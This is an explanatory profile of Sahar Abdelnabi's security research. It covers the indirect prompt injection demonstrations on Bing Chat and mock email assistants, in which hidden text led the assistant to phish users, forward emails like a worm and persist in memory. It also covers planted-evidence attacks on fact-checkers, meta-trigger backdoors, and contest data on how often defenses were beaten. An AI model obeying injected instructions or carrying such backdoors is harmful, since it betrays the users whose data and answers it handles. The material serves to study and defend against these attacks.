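# Sahar Abdelnabi's research on language model security and multi-agent behavior

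## Abdelnabi's career and the question behind her work

Sahar Abdelnabi is a computer scientist who studies AI security and safety. She leads the COMPASS research group in Tübingen, Germany. She is best known for a 2023 paper that named indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email so that an AI system that reads the text will follow them. She shares first authorship of the paper with Kai Greshake, and four others co-wrote it. The US standards agency NIST, the security organizations MITRE and OWASP, and Microsoft have taken up the work, according to *Sahar Abdelnabi*, a short official biography from the ELLIS Institute Tübingen. She also studies automated fact-checking, ways to deceive it, and AI systems that negotiate or share information with one another.

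### Career

Abdelnabi earned her first degrees in computer engineering at Ain Shams University in Egypt and worked in the country from 2013 to 2017 as a quality assurance engineer at Mentor Graphics, which makes electronics design software. She then moved to Germany for a second master's degree, at Saarland University. Mario Fritz advised her on it, according to her CV, and remained her adviser when she began a doctorate in 2019 at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security. Fritz is a faculty member at CISPA and a professor at Saarland University, and has coordinated the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), a network of European research institutions. Her early doctoral work included VisualPhishNet (2020), a system that detects new phishing websites by their visual similarity to the sites they imitate.

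In February 2024, Abdelnabi began working in Cambridge, England, for the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of security flaws. She did research there and assessed vulnerabilities that outsiders reported through Microsoft's AI bug bounty, a program that pays people for finding flaws. Her team shared responsibility for the guidelines Microsoft uses to grade the severity of AI flaws, and it made recommendations on individual reports. She defended her thesis in December 2024.

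Abdelnabi kept publishing with Fritz after she left for industry. Her entry in dblp, a public computer science bibliography, lists several of their papers from 2024 and 2025. Her CV shows no postdoctoral post at CISPA, so the projects she began with the group after the move are best understood as collaborations. Publication dates can mislead, since some papers that came out in 2024 were first drafted in 2023, while she was still a full-time doctoral student. One collaboration, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025), won a best paper award at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. It showed that when language models pick one value out of many, their choice drifts from what is statistically normal toward what is ideal.

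COMPASS ("COoperative Machine intelligence for People-Aligned Safe Systems") started on October 1, 2025. Abdelnabi runs it as a principal investigator at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and an independent group leader at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. She is also affiliated with the Tübingen AI Center. In June 2026 she was selected for the scientific panel of the EU's AI Act, a body of 60 independent experts, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's announcement, *PIs Sahar & Maksym join EU AI Act* (2026). The panel alerts authorities to systemic risks from general-purpose AI models and advises on how to classify and evaluate those models.

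### An assistant that reads email

Most of the terms needed to follow Abdelnabi's research come up in one everyday example from her *Research Statement*, in which a person tells an AI assistant, "Summarize my emails."

The core of the assistant is a large language model (LLM), a neural network that has learned from a large amount of text to continue or answer the text it receives. The model cannot open a mailbox, so a conventional program fetches the emails and places them next to the user's request, a step called retrieval. The model then reads the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the full text of the emails as one stretch of text, called its context window, and produces its answer from that.

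An assistant that can only write summaries can do no worse than write a bad one, but many assistants can also use tools, such as calendar search and messaging. The surrounding program lists these tools in the context window, along with the format for requesting them. When the model's output contains a request in that format, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the context window and lets the model continue. An LLM set up to act over several steps in this way is called an agent. It may send messages to people or to other agents.

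Suppose one of the emails contains the sentence "please send a confirmation email as soon as you can". A human secretary would see that the sender wrote this to the owner of the mailbox, and that the owner asked only for a summary. The model gets both the owner's request and the sender's through the same channel, and it may respond to the sender's by sending an email that the owner never authorized. Developers mark where the user's words begin and train models to give those words priority, but the marks are only one of many cues that shape the output, so they cannot guarantee that priority.

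The assistant in this story does the wrong thing even though the email is ordinary and polite and no attacker is involved. An attacker needs only to replace the polite sentence with a harmful one, such as a request to forward the mailbox's contents to a stranger.

### Context as the common thread

In the same research statement, written while she was at Microsoft, Abdelnabi uses the word "context" to connect most of her work. She attributes many AI failures to systems not recognizing the context of a text, such as who wrote it, whether its source deserves trust, or who is supposed to see it.

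Fact-checking fits because a program that checks claims has to weigh its sources, and it reaches wrong verdicts when it gives false evidence planted online the same weight as the rest. Prompt injection fits because the model treats a stranger's sentence as though the user had written it. Abdelnabi calls "who is the user" a context problem. Privacy among agents fits because whether a fact is proper to share depends on the setting. For example, an assistant may properly tell a clinic about an illness but not a travel agency. This view of privacy is called contextual integrity, and it defines sharing as proper when it follows the norms of the setting that the information came from.

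She also groups her early work on watermarking under this heading. A watermark is a hidden signal in generated text or images that a matching decoder can read. In 2020 and 2021, she and her colleagues trained networks to embed a short binary message and recover it, with as little damage to the text or image as possible. The watermark marks the content's origin, so a system doesn't have to infer it. Abdelnabi is cautious about how far this approach can go. She sees the most promise where no motivated adversary is trying to remove the mark, for example in keeping machine-written text out of the training data of later models.

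Abdelnabi's job gave her some support for the thesis from outside the laboratory. She writes that at Microsoft she saw exploits in which the company's Copilot assistants prioritized malicious or false emails from outside an organization over the organization's own documents. Those emails resemble the planted evidence in her fact-checking research, which she did before chatbots were widely used. This is a practitioner's observation, though, and she gives no figures.

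Abdelnabi drew this connection in retrospect, after publishing the papers on watermarking, fact-checking and prompt injection. The statement in which she drew it also sets out her plans for her own research group, and a document of that kind benefits from a single clear story. Some of her work doesn't fit the story. The statement separately covers her work on biased choices and a project on using LLMs to guess missing variables in scientific models, and neither has much to do with who wrote a text or who may read it.

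Another difficulty is that "context" covers several properties that don't always occur together. An email can come from a verified colleague and be accurate in every detail, and the assistant still shouldn't take instructions from it. A detector for false emails would miss it. The thesis therefore works better as a way to classify failures than as an explanation of them, and none of the early experiments were designed to test whether the failures share a cause.

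The statement contains one proposal that would address several of these problems together. A developer would divide the model's input into segments and label each one, for instance by how trustworthy it is and whether it is public or private. The developer would then train the model to produce output that matches a requested label. If the requested label is "public", nothing from a "private" segment should influence the output. The same scheme could mark an email as material to read and the user's request as an instruction to follow. The statement presents this as a plan and reports no results.

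The idea began as a summary of earlier work, but by 2026 it had become a premise for new research. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) apply contextual integrity to prompt injection. The usual defense tries to separate data from instructions, so that nothing in an email counts as a command. They report that this defense misses attacks that manipulate the context and also disrupts appropriate behavior. For example, a strict rule against acting on emails prevents the email assistant's unwanted confirmation, but it also makes the assistant useless to someone who says "deal with whatever my landlord needs". If the rule is relaxed for the landlord, an attacker can write a convincing email in the landlord's name.

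Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generalize this into what they call an impossibility argument: an adversary can always construct a context in which a forbidden flow of information looks legitimate, and a defender who tightens the norms in response will block some legitimate flows. This challenges the original thesis, because poor understanding of context is not the only cause of failure. A system learns about its context largely from text, which other people can write. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian therefore offer contextual integrity as a framework for evaluating agents and training them to respect norms, not as a complete defense.

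### The COMPASS agenda

The group studies agents, especially agents that stay in use for a long time or deal with other agents. Its page at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, *Cooperative Machine Intelligence for People-Aligned Safe Systems*, lists many topics, including contextual integrity, agents with long-term memory, self-improving agents, manipulation and deception. In *Work with Sahar Abdelnabi*, a form for applicants, Abdelnabi adds the gradual loss of human control through long interaction with agents. She also names two hopeful uses, scientific discovery and mediation between people who disagree.

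This agenda departs most clearly from the email example in its attention to memory. An assistant that remembers its user can adapt to that person's habits, but Abdelnabi warns in her research statement that it may also become an echo chamber for the user's existing preferences or gather knowledge that makes manipulation easier. She also considers backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that someone deliberately trains into a model and that a particular trigger sets off. Earlier researchers had used a future date as the trigger. Abdelnabi proposes studying a "meta-trigger", which would fire only once the agent had collected certain information about its user. A test before release would probably miss it because the agent would not yet have collected any information.

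Sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, has since become more prominent in her work. It is listed first among the research areas in a May notice from ELLIS (2026) seeking three or four doctoral students for the group. It is also the subject of a grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, which the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PI Sahar Abdelnabi Awarded Funding from Coefficient Giving* describes as support for "context-sensitive" benchmarks and training methods. Context matters because agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, so a test that only counts how often a model agrees would measure the wrong thing.

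### Four ways of gathering evidence

Abdelnabi and her co-authors have used controlled experiments, demonstrations on live products, a public contest and simulations. These kinds of study support different conclusions, even when the subject is the same email assistant.

In a controlled experiment, researchers could give the assistant the same hundred emails twice, once unchanged and once with an added instruction, and count how often it abandons the summary. Because only the instruction changed, it must account for any difference beyond chance variation in the model's answers. The result may not hold for other emails, models or wordings. This limit matters most when testing a defense, because a filter that catches every attack in a fixed collection may fail against an adaptive attack, one designed by somebody who knows how the filter works. After a workshop on autonomous agents in computer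 security, Abdelnabi co-wrote a broader warning about such tests, *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026). The paper identifies three classes of vulnerability in how researchers benchmark agents and concludes that "the benchmarks themselves are not yet secure".

A demonstration on a live product proves a narrower point. If researchers send an email to an assistant that people actually use and the assistant leaks a document, that single success proves the product was vulnerable that day, even with whatever hidden protections its maker had installed. A failed attempt proves very little, and one success doesn't show how often the attack would work. The maker can also change the product the following week, after which nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

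In a public contest, the organizers set up the assistant with its defenses and invite strangers to break it. The contestants bring more ingenuity than one laboratory has, and they can adjust their attacks as they learn what fails. If they break a defense, then people with that much time and information can beat it, but a defense that survives may still fail against other attackers or under other rules. The success rate also needs careful interpretation because it depends on how many clumsy first attempts people submit, and criminals may have different aims and more patience than the contestants.

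Simulations suit questions about groups. Researchers give several agents roles, private goals and a set of rules, then record what the agents write to each other. They can run the same situation many times, or replace one cooperative agent with a greedy one and see which agents lose out. They also know every agent's secrets, so they can tell when one leaks, which is rarely possible in a real organization. In her statement, Abdelnabi also favors simulations over fixed lists of questions because such lists end up in the training data of later models, while a game is easy to change or make harder. A simulation can show that agents are able to deceive or exploit one another under certain rules. Whether it also shows how often they would do so in a real company depends on how closely the simulated setting resembles that company, which researchers cannot determine by running the simulation more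 times.

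## Controlled experiments on fact-checking and misinformation

Abdelnabi's doctoral work on misinformation began with ways to mark machine-generated content at its source, then turned to unmarked content, which has to be checked against other sources. She trained neural networks on fixed datasets of text and images and measured their accuracy on held-out examples. She could then remove web evidence or add a false sentence and measure how much accuracy changed.

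### Watermarks in text and images

Abdelnabi and Fritz (2020), in *Adversarial Watermarking Transformer*, trained two networks together. The hiding network encodes a message of four binary digits in a passage of about 80 words by making small changes to the wording. In one passage, it changed "at the ruins" to "on the ruins". The revealing network receives only the altered passage and must recover the four digits. The networks develop their own code during training, without a list of which words stand for 0 or 1.

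A third network, the adversary of the title, classifies passages as altered or untouched, and training penalizes the hiding network whenever the adversary is right. Without this penalty, the hiding network repeatedly made crude substitutions, such as replacing "the" with rare names like "Milton". A separate classifier then detected the altered text with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. With the adversary and some selection among outputs, that score fell to 0.53.

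Recovering the message and preserving the text pull against each other, since a passage left alone carries no message. The revealing network recovered 97% of the digits when the hiding network made one attempt per passage. When Abdelnabi and Fritz generated 30 versions and kept the most natural one, the text improved but recovery dropped to about 85%. Longer documents can make up for this. A 400-word article holds 20 digits, and at 85% accuracy about 17 of them would match the owner's watermark. The probability of matching at least *k* of *n* digits by pure guessing is

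$$\Pr(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} 0.5^n$$

which for 17 out of 20 comes to roughly 1 in 780.

The watermark also survived some tampering. When an attacker trained a similar system and used it to add a second watermark, recovery of the first fell by about 13 percentage points and the text suffered damage. However, an attacker with the original networks could remove the watermark almost completely. The experiments used Wikipedia text as a stand-in for machine-written articles.

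In *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models* (2020), Yu, Skripniuk, Abdelnabi and colleagues hid the same 100-digit code in every training image, then trained image generators in the ordinary way. The code reappeared in the pictures the generators produced. A decoder recovered at least 98% of the digits in every test but one, where it recovered 93%. With two older hiding techniques, recovery was close to chance. The method helps developers who publish their models because users have no separate watermarking step to switch off.

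Abdelnabi writes in her research statement that this work was the first to call for developers to release generative models responsibly by watermarking their output. Taken broadly, that isn't right, because Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues had already watermarked machine translations at Google in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (2011). Their system used a secret numerical rule to choose among translations of similar quality, and they detected the resulting pattern with the same kind of probability test. They wanted to keep the company's own translations out of the training data for later systems, which is also one of the uses Abdelnabi now finds most promising. Her claim is more plausible if it refers only to watermarks as a safeguard against the misuse of generative models, which was not the purpose of the 2011 work.

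### Checking a photograph against its caption

An out-of-context image, which pairs a genuine photograph with a false caption, takes no technical skill to make, and watermarks don't help against it. In *Open-Domain, Content-based, Multi-modal Fact-checking of Out-of-Context Images* (2021), Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz built a system that looks for these mismatches on the web. They presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2022.

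Suppose a post shows a flooded market square with the caption "Floodwater covers the market square in Aldermoor, May 2021". (The town is invented.) The photograph does show Aldermoor, but a newspaper photographer took it in 2013.

The system first runs a reverse image search, which returns up to 20 web pages where the picture has appeared, and a crawler collects the pages' titles and the picture's captions. For the flood, some of these would come from 2013 news reports. The system then runs an image search using the caption being checked and keeps up to ten results. Those might show the same square in 2021, perhaps dry or under water in a different flood.

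The Consistency-Checking Network compares the caption with the text returned by the search, and the photograph with the images returned. Many search results are irrelevant, such as pictures of other towns, so the network learns to weight each item by its relevance to the claim. It also compares the photograph directly with its caption using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP alone would probably not flag the Aldermoor post, because the picture does show a flooded square. A final classifier combines the comparisons into a probability that the pairing is false.

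The captions from 2013 would be the most useful evidence here. The case is still hard because the network has no separate step for comparing dates, and the town, the square and the flood all match.

Abdelnabi and colleagues trained and tested the system on NewsCLIPpings, a dataset built from articles in the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post. Its creators made the false examples automatically by pairing a real caption with a convincing but unrelated news photograph. Abdelnabi's team used a version with 71,072 training pairs and 7,264 test pairs. The full system classified 84.7% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 66.1% for a version of CLIP that the team had trained for the task but given no web evidence.

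Because the true pairs came from published articles, the search could find the original article, and the network could use its presence to label the pair true. To prevent this, the team excluded exact matches from the original website. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 80.3%, and later improvements to the network raised it to the final figure. The gain from web evidence therefore doesn't come mainly from finding the original article.

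The team also showed eight crowd workers the retrieved evidence and had them judge 100 pairs. Their average accuracy was 81%, about the same as the network's 80% on those pairs, and the best worker reached 89%. In a second study, workers were more accurate with the evidence the network had weighted most heavily (86.2%) than with the evidence it had weighted least (77.7%), which suggests that the weights could help a human checker decide what to read first. In a research statement, Abdelnabi calls this a large-scale user study, but each group had only eight workers.

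The experiment left out sources that contradict one another. Abdelnabi and colleagues had not seen such contradictions in their dataset and noted that studying them might require poisoning the search results.

### Hiding evidence and planting it

Abdelnabi's next project, *Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022), takes the perspective of an attacker who alters the evidence that an automated fact-checker reads. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2023. It classifies such attacks by the attacker's goal, how much of the original text the attack must preserve, the tools required and the attacker's knowledge of the target.

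The attacker has one of two aims, camouflaging or planting. Camouflaging hides the evidence that would settle a claim. If the claim is that Aldermoor flooded in 2021, the attacker might rewrite an encyclopedia's account of the flood to omit the year. Every remaining sentence can be true, but the fact-checker can't reach a verdict. Planting adds false support for a claim, such as a new sentence saying the flood happened in 2021.

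The experiments used FEVER, a dataset of more than 185,000 claims that people wrote from Wikipedia and labeled as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The main target was KGAT, a fact-checker that retrieves five sentences and weighs them together. The attacker never had access to the part of KGAT that gives the verdict. In the main tests, the attacker had a copy of the part that retrieves sentences and the full training data, but attacks built with a different retrieval model, or with a tenth of the data, were almost as effective.

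The table gives KGAT's accuracy on each kind of claim, in percent. A dash marks a combination without a reported result.

| Attack | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| Camouflaging: paraphrase that omits the key detail | 51.0 | 54.3 | – |
| Camouflaging: changes invisible to a human reader (strongest version) | 25.9 | 42.6 | – |
| Planting: existing evidence rewritten to agree with the claim | – | 38.4 | – |
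| Planting: newly generated supporting sentences | – | 42.0 | 32.2 |

Camouflaging hardly changed accuracy unless the attacker replaced the original sentence in the collection. Planting worked even when all the correct evidence was still there, as it was in the tests behind the table's planting results. In a direct comparison using a simpler form of rewriting, accuracy on refuted claims was 51.2% when the original evidence remained and only slightly lower, at 49.2%, when the attacker removed it. A single planted sentence could do serious damage.

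Abdelnabi and Fritz suspect that, when the evidence conflicted, the models looked for any sentence that agreed with the claim and gave little weight to the rest. The result of their attacks on true claims fits this explanation. KGAT correctly accepted the claim that Fox 2000 Pictures released the film *Soul Food*. It still accepted the claim after they planted three sentences crediting Columbia Pictures, and its confidence fell only from 0.96 to 0.86. A preference for agreement would explain both this apparent robustness and why one planted sentence could make a false claim pass.

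The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. Many claims in FEVER have few pieces of correct evidence, which also makes a planted sentence more influential. Abdelnabi and Fritz point out that the models had never trained on contradictory evidence, but they did not run the natural test of training a model on it.

Abdelnabi and Fritz did not edit the real Wikipedia, where volunteers might have removed the false sentences within minutes. On the wider web, a planted page also has to rank high enough in a search for the fact-checker to find it, and it may compete with many independent sources, but an attacker can publish a new website without getting past any editor. The accuracy figures therefore measure the damage once false evidence is in the collection, not how often an attacker could get it there.

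Stored evidence also goes out of date. *CAAFC*, a 2026 fact-checking system, compares the evidence in existing datasets with fresh Google results. In two of the datasets, whenever the stored evidence and the new results differed because of timing, a majority of three LLMs chose the new results.

### Fact-checkers built on large language models

Newer systems still search with both the image and the text, but an LLM now does the reasoning. In *DEFAME*, Braun, Rothermel and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier image-and-text checkers, among which they count Abdelnabi's, for often relying on superficial similarity and failing to explain their verdicts in words. In their system, an LLM chooses among several search tools, writes a report on what it finds and searches again if it needs more evidence. On 300 claims that postdate GPT-4o's training data, GPT-4o alone classified 35.2% correctly, and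 the full system built on it classified 69.7% correctly. On a separate benchmark of images and captions, removing reverse image search, the step that would expose the Aldermoor photograph, cut accuracy from 83.9% to 73.7%.

Phan, Le-Duc and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Checking at Scale*, report higher scores on COSMOS, another out-of-context image dataset. OpenAI's o4-mini model scored 86.2% alone and 96.0% with web search. Their method first checks whether any website already describes the pairing as out of context, so part of the gain may come from finding other people's fact-checks. Braun and colleagues excluded major fact-checking sites from their searches to avoid this.

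Performance also varies greatly with the material. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, ran nine systems on four datasets. The system that did best on biomedical claims scored 0.70 on them and 0.31 on climate claims from social media. Giving the systems the correct evidence instead of the evidence they had retrieved raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. An overall score can also hide weaknesses within a single dataset. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, split LLM answers into 1,913 claims and found that all six models they tested were worse at checking claims that directly answered the question than side details.

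Conflicting evidence remains a problem. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 611 claims for which a Google search returned both supporting and opposing pages. One approach is to have a model judge each passage separately and take a majority vote. With the open model Mistral, this gave 79.5% accuracy, no better than always answering "no", which was correct for 486 of the 611 claims. GPT-4o had no clear advantage over the open models.

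When Mistral read all the passages together, telling it each source's reputation raised its accuracy from 77.6% to 79.9%, with a similar gain on a measure that gives "yes" and "no" equal weight. Ranking passages by credibility sometimes made results worse, because a reputable source may contain nothing relevant. People also found the task hard. Four language-processing researchers who tried a sample of 20 claims were right only about half the time and often answered "unsure".

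Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this weakness. One of the datasets Usmanova and colleagues used, a set of climate claims checked against Wikipedia, has so few claims labeled "conflicting evidence" that a system could get them all wrong and lose little accuracy. Even so, no system classified more than 45% of that dataset correctly. Like Ge and colleagues, they tested Llama 3.1, a model from 2024. Stronger current models may do better, but these tests don't show by how much.

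Developers have started to design fact-checkers to handle conflicting or planted evidence. *CoVer* (2026) describes one dedicated to resolving conflicts between pieces of evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes another, whose prompt requires that conflicting evidence be "exposed, not outvoted by repeated or copied passages". This rule addresses an attacker who floods the web with copies of one false story. The prompt also forbids the model to follow instructions in the retrieved passages, since a planted page can contain commands as well as false facts.

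## Prompt injection in live products, laboratory tests and a public contest

An attacker can use indirect prompt injection without a password or access to the victim's computer. To target the email assistant, the attacker sends the owner an email and waits for them to ask for a summary.

Perez and Ribeiro described direct prompt injection in 2022, in which the user is the attacker and tries to override or extract the developer's instructions. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues named the indirect attack, in which the user is the victim, in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits them with the first systematic account of it. Abdelnabi writes in her research statement that she and her colleagues were the first in the academic community to observe the problem. The limit to academia matters because the 2023 paper itself mentions users who put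 instructions for Bing Chat on their personal web pages.

### Demonstrations on Bing Chat and mock applications

Greshake and Christoph Endres, of the Saarbrücken security company sequire technology, brought the idea to researchers at CISPA in mid-February 2023, according to Koltermann (2023), in *Security vulnerabilities in AI chatbots uncovered through successful cooperation between CISPA researchers*. The group ran its first experiments and wrote them up within a week. It had no access to Bing Chat yet, so it gave a GPT-3 model simulated tools, such as an email reader and a Wikipedia search. In an interview for The CyberWire's *A dark side to LLMs* (2023), Abdelnabi recalled that an assistant able to read and send email had seemed "a bit of sci-fi" at the time. A few weeks later, the group repeated the attacks on GPT-4 and Bing Chat, where they worked better than on GPT-3.

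Greshake and colleagues sort the attacks by how the text arrives and what harm it does. An attacker can leave the text where a search engine or coding assistant will retrieve it, send it by email, or trick users into pasting it. The harms are data theft, fraud, the spread of malware, intrusion into connected systems, manipulated answers and loss of service. They classified threats instead of techniques so that the scheme would still apply as techniques improved.

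To test Bing Chat without exposing the public, the researchers wrote web pages and kept them on their own computers. They opened the pages in Microsoft's Edge browser, where a Bing Chat sidebar could read the current page. Hidden text on these pages made the chatbot press the user for their real name, promote a fraudulent link, deny a well-known historical fact, leave out a particular newspaper or stop giving useful answers. Bing Chat blocked some prompts when a user typed them but followed them when they came from a page.

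The researchers tested the email attacks only on a mock application, which they built on GPT-4 and supplied with prepared messages. One malicious email caused the assistant to look up the owner's contacts and forward the email to them, as a computer worm would. In another test, the assistant saved injected text to its long-term memory and came under the attacker's control again in a later session. The researchers could not try either attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot because they had no access to it. They influenced GitHub Copilot's code suggestions, but the effect was considerably weaker in larger programs.

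Greshake and colleagues did not report a success rate for their demonstrations. They left that for later because the result of a conversation depends on what the user asks first and how they follow up. However, they noted that their prompts often worked on the first attempt, which suggests that the attacks took little skill.

The group disclosed the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft, though it called the vulnerability's novelty "a grey area" because it was already well known that prompts steer these models. According to Koltermann, the companies had not fully fixed the problem by August 2023. Abdelnabi writes that it later became the main AI flaw that Microsoft's bug bounty treats as important or critical.

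Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) warned about indirect prompt injection in July 2023. Its page *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023) calls the problem an "intrinsic vulnerability" of language models built into applications. BSI recommended that a human approve potentially critical actions. In lecture slides, Endres says that the group's research informed both this warning and OWASP's decision to rank prompt injection first among threats to LLMs, and that Greshake helped write the OWASP document. Endres is a co-author with an interest in the credit, and the OWASP entry also covers direct attacks. In later guidance, BSI warned that even leading AI providers struggle to defend against instructions hidden in websites, emails and code, according to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*.

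### Measuring the separation of instructions and data

Greshake and colleagues blamed the attacks on a blurred line between instructions and data. Other software usually keeps the two apart. A processor, for example, can refuse to run anything stored in a region of memory marked as data. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) set out to define and measure the same separation in language models. They presented the paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025.

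Their definition treats a model *g* as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task *s*, a text *d* and an unrelated request *x*, which they call the probe. The separation score is

$$\mathrm{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)}\; D\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

where *D* measures how much the model's possible outputs differ between the two arrangements, and the average runs over many examples. If the model answers the probe equally readily in either place, the outputs match and the score is zero. A model that separates the two inputs would answer the probe among the instructions and treat it as ordinary text among the data.

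Nobody can compute this directly, because a model has too many possible outputs. The researchers therefore chose probes with a one-word answer that would hardly ever appear otherwise. In one example, the task is to judge whether a product review is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe. The practical score counts only the probes that a model answers when they are in the instructions. It is the share of those probes that the model leaves unanswered when they are in the data.

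The test set, SEP, has 9,160 items built from 100 handwritten probes and 300 kinds of task. The researchers tested nine models, with instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's message. The table gives the separation score and the share of probes that the models answered when they were supposed to, a rough check that they remained useful. All figures are percentages.

| Models and treatment | Separation | Probes answered among instructions |
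|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no special treatment | 20.8 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Seven open models, no special treatment | 37.5 | 67.8 |
| Seven open models, best prompt | 52.6 | 62.3 |
| Seven open models, extra training | about 96 | 50.0 |

Larger models were no better at separating instructions from data. GPT-4 scored below GPT-3.5, and the larger Gemma model scored below the smaller one. Zverev and colleagues suspect that weaker models often skip the probe because they fail to do two things at once, rather than because they recognize it as data. Extra training nearly solved the separation problem but made the models much less responsive to legitimate requests. Llama 2, for instance, went from answering 83.3% of the probes placed in its instructions to answering 16.5%.

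The untreated scores probably exaggerate the problem, because developers train chat models to act on the user's message, which is where the test puts the data. GPT-4's good result with a prompt should also be treated with caution, since the researchers used GPT-4 to generate much of the test set. Even then, it answered hundreds of probes it should have ignored. Zverev and colleagues concluded that a real solution would probably need a change in architecture. *ASIDE* (2025) takes that approach and uses the same test to measure the result.

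The probes are harmless and not designed to succeed, so a score of 95% does not mean that 5% of attacks will work. Separating instructions from data would also not stop all deception. Abdelnabi saw Copilot assistants favor outside emails over internal documents, and such an email could mislead them with a false statement and no instruction. She suggests giving trusted sources more weight or carrying a label of trustworthiness through to the answer.

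### Reading the model's reaction

A developer who can't make a model separate instructions from data might still be able to detect when it confuses them. Scanning incoming text for instructions would flag many ordinary emails, because they are full of instructions too. In *On Security and Safety Challenges Posed by LLMs*, a talk to doctoral students, Abdelnabi (2024) asked, "what are instructions even?" Her approach leaves that question open and detects how the model reacts to the text.

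Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, built a detector on this principle, called TaskTracker, and presented it at the security conference SaTML in 2025. They describe an injection as task drift, a departure from the user's task after the model reads outside text. The detector records the model's activations twice, once when the model has read only the user's request and once when it has also read the email. Each time it takes the activations at the last position of the input, then subtracts:

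$$\Delta = \mathrm{Act}(\text{request} + \text{email}) - \mathrm{Act}(\text{request})$$

A linear probe (a simple classifier, unrelated to the probes in SEP, which are questions) uses this difference to predict whether the email introduced another task. The team trained it on harmless material, such as Wikipedia paragraphs with an unrelated trivia question inserted, and tested it on malicious requests and coding tasks that were absent from its training data.

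The team measured detection by ROC AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random poisoned text above a random clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. With activations from a suitable layer, the linear probe reached at least 0.99 on all six models. On one of them, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-3, the probe scored 0.996, compared with 0.988 for Prompt Shields, Microsoft's text classifier, and 0.974 for Meta's Prompt Guard.

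Some of the experiments support examining the model's reaction to a text instead of the text itself. In one, the team put the same questions into paragraphs either as commands to the model or as a natural part of the prose. Using the model's later layers, the probe distinguished the two almost perfectly. In another test, the model summarized old chatbot conversations, which are full of requests. The more firmly the prompt told the model to ignore those requests, the weaker the drift signal became, until it matched the signal from clean text.

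However, the signal was about equally strong whether or not the model then carried out the injected task. The detector therefore seems to register that the model has picked up an instruction, and it will also flag attacks that would have failed. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider this an advantage, because detecting drift is easier than predicting whether an attack will succeed. They also say they don't know exactly what the activations capture.

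The probe's near-perfect scores dropped on harder material. It scored 0.934 on a private Microsoft collection of about 13,000 examples, which had longer documents, more languages and subtler wording. A proprietary classifier trained on similar data scored 0.959. After the team retrained the probe on the same data, it scored 0.989. The team also tried two attacks designed to evade the probe, and both failed, but this is a weak test because the team was testing its own detector and tried only two attacks.

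### The LLMail-Inject contest

The organizers of a 2024 SaTML capture-the-flag contest report 44 accepted defenses and 137,063 attacking chats in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024). According to Abdelnabi, every defense failed at least once. For the next contest, she and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere switched to indirect attacks on an email assistant. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. By then, email attacks were no longer limited to mock applications. In 2025, Microsoft published an official vulnerability notice for an email attack against Microsoft 365 Copilot.

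Contestants wrote an email to a simulated user, who then asked the assistant to summarize recent messages or answer a question about them. A contestant won a level if the assistant sent a particular message to a particular address without the user's permission. In the hardest scenario, the message had to contain a confidential figure from another email. The assistant ran on either Phi-3 or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

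The contest had five defenses. One marked the outside text and told the model not to follow instructions in it. The others were a text classifier, the TaskTracker probe, a second LLM that judged whether the emails contained an attack, and a combination of all four. The organizers told contestants how the defenses worked, gave feedback on every submission and didn't penalize failure, so they could adapt their attacks. The organizers kept the assistant's replies and its exact instructions secret.

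Across two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions. In the first phase, about 3,000 of some 371,000 submissions (0.8%) succeeded completely. Another 21,400 would have succeeded if a detector had not caught them. Attacks that evaded the detectors were less effective against the assistant, which tried to send an email in response to only 4% of them, compared with about 19% of those the detectors caught.

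Even a success rate of 0.8% can be a risk, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.8% chance, someone who made 100 attempts would more likely than not succeed at least once. For this reason, Abdelnabi and colleagues also counted how many teams beat each defense. The table shows the share of teams that eventually succeeded, among those that tried, in the hardest scenario with GPT-4o-mini. The last column gives the average number of submissions that successful teams made before their first success, across all four scenarios.

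| Defense | Teams that succeeded | Submissions before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 |
| Marking outside text | 52.9% | – |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 506 |
| All combined | 16.6% | – |

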